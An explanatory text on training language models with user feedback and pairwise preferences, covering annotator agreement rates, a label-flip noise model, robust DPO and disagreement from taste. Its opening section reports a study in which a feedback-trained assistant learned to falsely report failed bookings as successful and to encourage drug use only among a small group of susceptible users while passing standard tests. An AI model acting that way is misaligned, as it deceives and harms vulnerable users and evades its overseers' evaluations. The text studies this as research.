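People don't all reward the same things, and a model can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with KTO on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models.

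In one scenario, the tool the assistant used to book a trip failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the assistant learned to give it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in almost all cases.

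Not everyone would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated that scenario with only 2% of users rewarding it. The assistant learned to recognize these users and encourage them to take drugs, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without this hint.

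Averaging over users doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can infer from the conversation what kind of user it has. It gets the highest reward by giving each group what it likes. The harm is barely visible in an average over all users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead.

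Williams and colleagues argue that the cause is imperfect feedback rather than KTO, and a different training method gave similar results in preliminary tests. But they had no real users, and they chose scenarios in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The study therefore shows that a model can learn from a small group's feedback to behave badly towards that group, but not how often this happens in real products.

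### The case for using the clicks anyway

Thumbs data costs almost nothing, and it comes from people using the assistant for their own tasks. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their priorities may differ from those of users, as Han and colleagues point out. A person who asked for help with a letter knows better than an annotator whether the reply was what they needed. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that such cheap feedback makes it easier to hear from groups that are usually underrepresented.

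Some evidence suggests that the clicks reflect more than a passing mood. In Meta's data, if the share of replies a new user hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both click more and come back more. Continued use also doesn't prove that the replies were good for them.

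Clicks seem most trustworthy when developers use them to measure a model that hasn't trained on them. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts. The classifier's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Once a model trains on the same score, it may score highly just because it has learned to say goodbye.

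Individual votes can also help developers find problems. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone can read the conversation to find out what, without assuming anything about the users who didn't vote.

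## How much noise is in pairwise preference data, and what does it cost?

Two people choosing the better of two language model outputs typically agree between 63% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. If random errors caused all the disagreement, training would take roughly two to four times as many comparisons as with perfect labels. But people also disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, and the labels alone don't show which is the cause.

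Paid annotators don't choose which replies to judge, so their comparisons avoid one fault of thumbs-up data. But a comparison is still partial feedback, because it only ranks two outputs. It doesn't show whether either one is good or how other outputs would have compared.

### How often do people agree?

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), hired labelers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yields a comparison for every pair. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. A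 newer test set, *HREF* (2024), has four human judgments of each pair.

| Study | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | 72% |
| | A labeler and a researcher | 77% |
| | Two researchers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened labelers | 73% |
| | Two unscreened labelers | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | 63% |
| *HREF* | One annotator and the other three | 67% |

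Lack of skill probably isn't the main cause of disagreement, because the researchers in the summary study agreed with each other no more than their labelers did. Screening didn't raise agreement in the second study. Bai and colleagues got the lowest agreement, but they let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" means and didn't select them for agreement.

Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared and what labelers are asked about them. In the summary study, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70% of the time about which reply was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was more harmless. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples, compared with the usual 60% to 75%.

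Some agreement rates look worse than they are because raters chose among more than two outputs. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), people chose the best of four, so guessing would produce only 25% agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Corrected for chance, this is a kappa of 0.47, almost the same as for 73% agreement on pairs (0.46). The researchers agreed with hired labelers about summaries only 38% of the time, a kappa of 0.17.

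Other published figures may overstate how much annotators agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of 40,476 comparisons, reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated 0.39 in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). They derived preferences from separate ratings of each reply and included every annotation, while the released version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement. If HelpSteer3-Preference was filtered in a similar way, the filtering would partly explain its high kappa.

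### What random errors cost

The simplest model of noise assumes that every pair has a right answer and that each labeler independently gives the wrong one with probability *f*, the flip rate. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$a = (1-f)^2 + f^2 = 1 - 2f(1-f)$$

Solving for *f* turns a published agreement rate into a flip rate:

$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

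To see what flips do to training, count a preference for the first output as +1 and for the second as −1. If the right answer is +1, the average label is (1 − *f*) − *f*, or 1 − 2*f*. The signal shrinks by that factor, while the scatter of the labels around it stays about the same or grows. To average out the scatter, the number of labels has to grow with the square of the shrinkage:

$$\frac{1}{(1-2f)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

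| Agreement | Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 77% | 13% | 1.9 |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 |
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 |
| 55% | 34% | 10 |

If people really prefer the shorter reply in 60% of pairs and the flip rate is 16%, the labels will favour it in only 56.8%. Distinguishing this 6.8-point lead over an even split from chance takes (10/6.8)², or about 2.2, times as many pairs as a 10-point lead would need for the same confidence.

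When chance agreement is 50%, 2*a* − 1 equals Cohen's kappa, so the cost of noise in this model is one divided by kappa.

### Why real errors aren't coin flips

People make more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose the flip rate is 5% for half of the pairs and 33% for the other half. Overall agreement is still 73%, but the average flip rate is 19% instead of 16%. If training gives every pair the same weight, it needs 2.6 times as many labels instead of 2.2 times. However, mistakes on close pairs do less harm, as with the translation pairs described earlier.

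Direct evidence also suggests that people's choices are less consistent on close pairs, but the effects are small or uncertain. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same replies again after three days. They chose the same reply in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference had been slight (59%) and in 34 of the other 46 (74%), a difference that could easily be chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3 to test whether one annotator's choice matched that of the others. It matched 3.65 percentage points more often when the others had expressed strong preferences. The test included only pairs on which the others agreed, so it left out many of the hardest cases.

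Labelers may also differ in accuracy. If two people have flip rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, their agreement rate *a* satisfies 2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − 2*f*<sub>2</sub>). The 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers implies a 25% flip rate only if both groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time, and training would need about 15 times as many labels as it would without flips.

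The errors are also not always independent. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 comparisons, and a labeler who ranks the best reply last gets eight of them wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled such comparisons as separate data, so they kept all the comparisons for a prompt in one batch.

Errors that people share are more dangerous because they don't reduce agreement. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Two people who don't click the link will agree, and the flip model will count their shared mistake as a correct label.

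### Adding noise on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage by adding errors to labels they treated as perfect. They first trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and took its scores as the truth. A smaller model, T5-Large, then wrote eight outputs for each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled each pair with the large model's scores and introduced mistakes in one of three ways:

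- They reversed labels at random, at the same rate for every pair.
- They reversed labels more often when the two scores were close.
- They added random error to each score before comparing the two.

They trained T5-Large on these pairs to summarize Reddit posts and reply helpfully in conversations. They then counted how often the large reward model preferred T5-Large's outputs after this training to those from before it.

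Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at a flip rate of 45% but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

The flip model predicts a curve of this shape. Raising the flip rate from zero to 10% multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.6, while raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies it by four, from about 6 to 25 times as many as with perfect labels. The human studies found flip rates of 16% and 25%, where the curve still rises slowly, which helps explain why preference training works despite so much disagreement.

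At a given flip rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. This is a little surprising, since misranking two outputs of nearly equal quality should matter less. The win rate may not show the difference because it measures how often the new output is better, not by how much.

T5-Large has only 770 million parameters, and no people judged the results, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current chatbots. The thresholds also vary between tasks. For example, reversing 40% of the rewards did little harm in the mathematics experiment by Lv and colleagues described earlier.

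### A loss that allows for mistakes

Training can also correct for flips directly. One method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the formula in the previous section for the best model under a drift penalty. That formula turns scores into probabilities, and DPO uses it in reverse, to find the scores for which the current model would be the best answer. The score of an output is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become since training began, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one output's score is subtracted from the other's:

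$$h = \beta\,\big(\log u_1 - \log u_2\big)$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is the current probability of the output the labeler chose, divided by its probability before training, and *u*<sub>2</sub> is the same ratio for the other output. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(*h*). Suppose training has raised the probability of "gave" from 0.3 to 0.45 and lowered the probability of "thought" from 0.2 to 0.1. The first ratio is 1.5 and the second is 0.5. With β = 1, the model predicts that 75% of people prefer "gave". The loss is 0.29 if the labeler chose "gave" and 1.39 if the labeler chose "thought".

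Now suppose "gave" is the right answer but a quarter of the labels are wrong. A model that predicts a 75% preference for "gave" has an average loss of 0.75 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.56, the lowest possible. Plain DPO therefore stops at 75% even if everyone prefers "gave", because it can't distinguish labeling errors from real preferences for "thought".

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. If *L* is the loss for the observed label and *L*′ is what the loss would be if the label were reversed, their solution is

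$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-f)\,L - f\,L'}{1-2f}$$

With *f* = 0.25, a correct label in the example has a loss of (0.75 × 0.29 − 0.25 × 1.39)/0.5 = −0.26, and a wrong one has a loss of 1.94. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.75 × (−0.26) + 0.25 × 1.94 = 0.29, which is the loss that error-free labels would give, so training can now raise the model's probability for the better output above 75%.

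An older correction, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-f)\,L + f\,L'$$

It makes the model less sure of every label, when the errors have already made it less sure. In the example, training would stop at 62.5%, which is further from the truth than with no correction.

The robust loss corrects the average, but it can't restore the information lost to noise. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds *f*/(1 − 2*f*) to the weight of every update, so wrong labels also move the model further in the wrong direction. Correct labels outweigh them because they are more common. In KTO, by contrast, wrong labels have little effect. Under simplifying assumptions, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method needs about 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as many samples as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as in the flip model.

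In their first experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs. Another model scored the reviews, and the researchers reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, training with the robust loss gave an average score of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

This was an easy test for the robust loss, because the flips were random, the flip rate was known and the researchers had discarded close pairs. They also tested the methods on the conversations collected by Bai and colleagues, assuming a flip rate of 10%. They report that the rate at which Llama-2-7B's replies beat the human-preferred ones rose by 51% with the robust loss, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with conservative DPO. Developers don't know the flip rate of real data, so they have to choose it by trying several values. A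 single rate also can't describe data in which close pairs flip more often.

### Label the same pair again, or a new one?

A developer who can afford three labels can use them on one pair or on three. In the flip model, the majority of three labels is wrong with probability

$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3$$

Labelers in the summary study agreed 72% of the time, which implies that a single label is wrong 17% of the time (the flip rate, *f*) and the majority of three labels is wrong 7.5% of the time. If a perfect label is worth 1, a single label is worth (1 − 2*f*)², or 0.44, and the majority of three is worth 0.72. But single labels on three different pairs are worth 1.32 together, nearly twice as much as three labels on one pair. New pairs also cover more prompts and more kinds of mistake.

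Stiennon and colleagues had enough repeated labels to check part of this. One labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed 77% of the time, close to the 78% that the flip model predicts. If the disagreement had come only from pairs on which everyone was guessing, taking a majority would not have helped. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Labelers spent 10% to 20% of their work on a shared set, mainly so that the researchers could monitor quality.

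Repeated labels make more sense when suitable prompts are scarce, or when reading a long pair takes most of the time and getting a second opinion takes little extra work. They are also the only way to measure how much people disagree, which a developer needs to know before choosing a flip rate for a robust loss.

Discarding doubtful labels is a cheaper way to raise quality, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In the summary study, dropping labels the labelers were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out workers with low agreement didn't help. Gao and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated on close pairs, training improved if they kept only pairs with a predicted preference of at least 80%, although this removed more than half the data. But they measured closeness with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't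 have. Filtering didn't help when errors were spread evenly over all pairs.

### Error or taste?

All these corrections assume that one answer is right. Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer short replies and 30% prefer long ones, and that three people judge each pair. If a developer keeps only unanimous pairs, 37% of the data remains, and 93% of those pairs favour the short reply. The result would be the same if everyone preferred short replies but chose wrongly 30% of the time. In that case the filter would have removed errors, but in the first case it removes most of the evidence that 30% of people prefer long replies.

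Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in preference data is of the first kind. They studied MultiPref, in which four people compared each of 10,000 pairs, and all the annotations for the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured opposite replies and at least one had a strong preference. In MultiPref 39% of the pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did.

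Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several, and the table leaves out two causes that applied to 5% of pairs or fewer.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
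| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply described the database software in the first person and the other produced a command prompt. Both are sensible readings of the request, so two careful people could easily prefer different replies.

The table shows that many diverging pairs involve matters on which people can reasonably differ, but it doesn't prove that taste caused the disagreement. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies and didn't ask the annotators. They also don't give the same breakdown for pairs on which people agreed. Replies to the same prompt often differ in length, so length differences might be common in those pairs too.

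Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair are closer together when the pair is contested. They picked a contested and an uncontested pair at random and measured how often the contested pair had the smaller gap. For ordinary Bradley-Terry models, it did 44% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing, even when training used every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A chatbot trained with such a model learns one side's preference as strongly as if everyone shared it.

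One remedy is a reward model that predicts an average score and a spread for each reply. When two replies have the same average and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call it a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split equally between the two replies. This model identified the contested pair 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model. The improvement is modest, but it lets developers find contested pairs without collecting several labels for each.

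### Asking the same person twice

If people disagree because their tastes differ, each person should be consistent with themselves. The translation students in the 2018 study were somewhat consistent, agreeing with their own earlier comparisons about twice as well as with each other's. The chatbot evidence gives less support to this explanation. In the three-day test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side only 68% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and that much inconsistency would also agree about 68% of the time, which is within the usual range for different people. But the test had only ten participants and 75 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

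Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in the training groups. Large differences between the groups would have produced a bigger drop. But the groups came from one team with the same instructions, and differences in taste within each group would barely show up in this test.

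*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third explanation, that people sometimes have no preference and answer because someone asked. Its evidence comes from ratings, not comparisons. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored two differently worded requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems 100 and 0 for harm. The same person's ratings of very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one of two datasets and 36% in the other.

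When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from a set of ratings of how harmful requests were, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters considered requests more harmful, by 13 points on average. The researchers think this shows that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. It could also be an effect of the scale, because someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look consistent. In that case the filter would favour strict raters over lenient ones, causing the loss of minority views that Zhang and colleagues worry about. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

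Some disagreement arises because the question is unclear. The annotators for *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, initially agreed with the researchers 60% to 70% of the time. They disagreed about whether a harmless answer also has to be correct, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. After the researchers replaced their overly simple criteria and discussed cases with the annotators almost daily, agreement rose to 88% to 92% within two months. In the flip model, noise then requires about 1.3 times as many labels, down from 2.5 to 5 times. But the researchers accepted a batch only if the annotators agreed with them on at least 90% of the items they inspected, so the annotators were learning the researchers' views on gun control as well as a clearer definition of harm.
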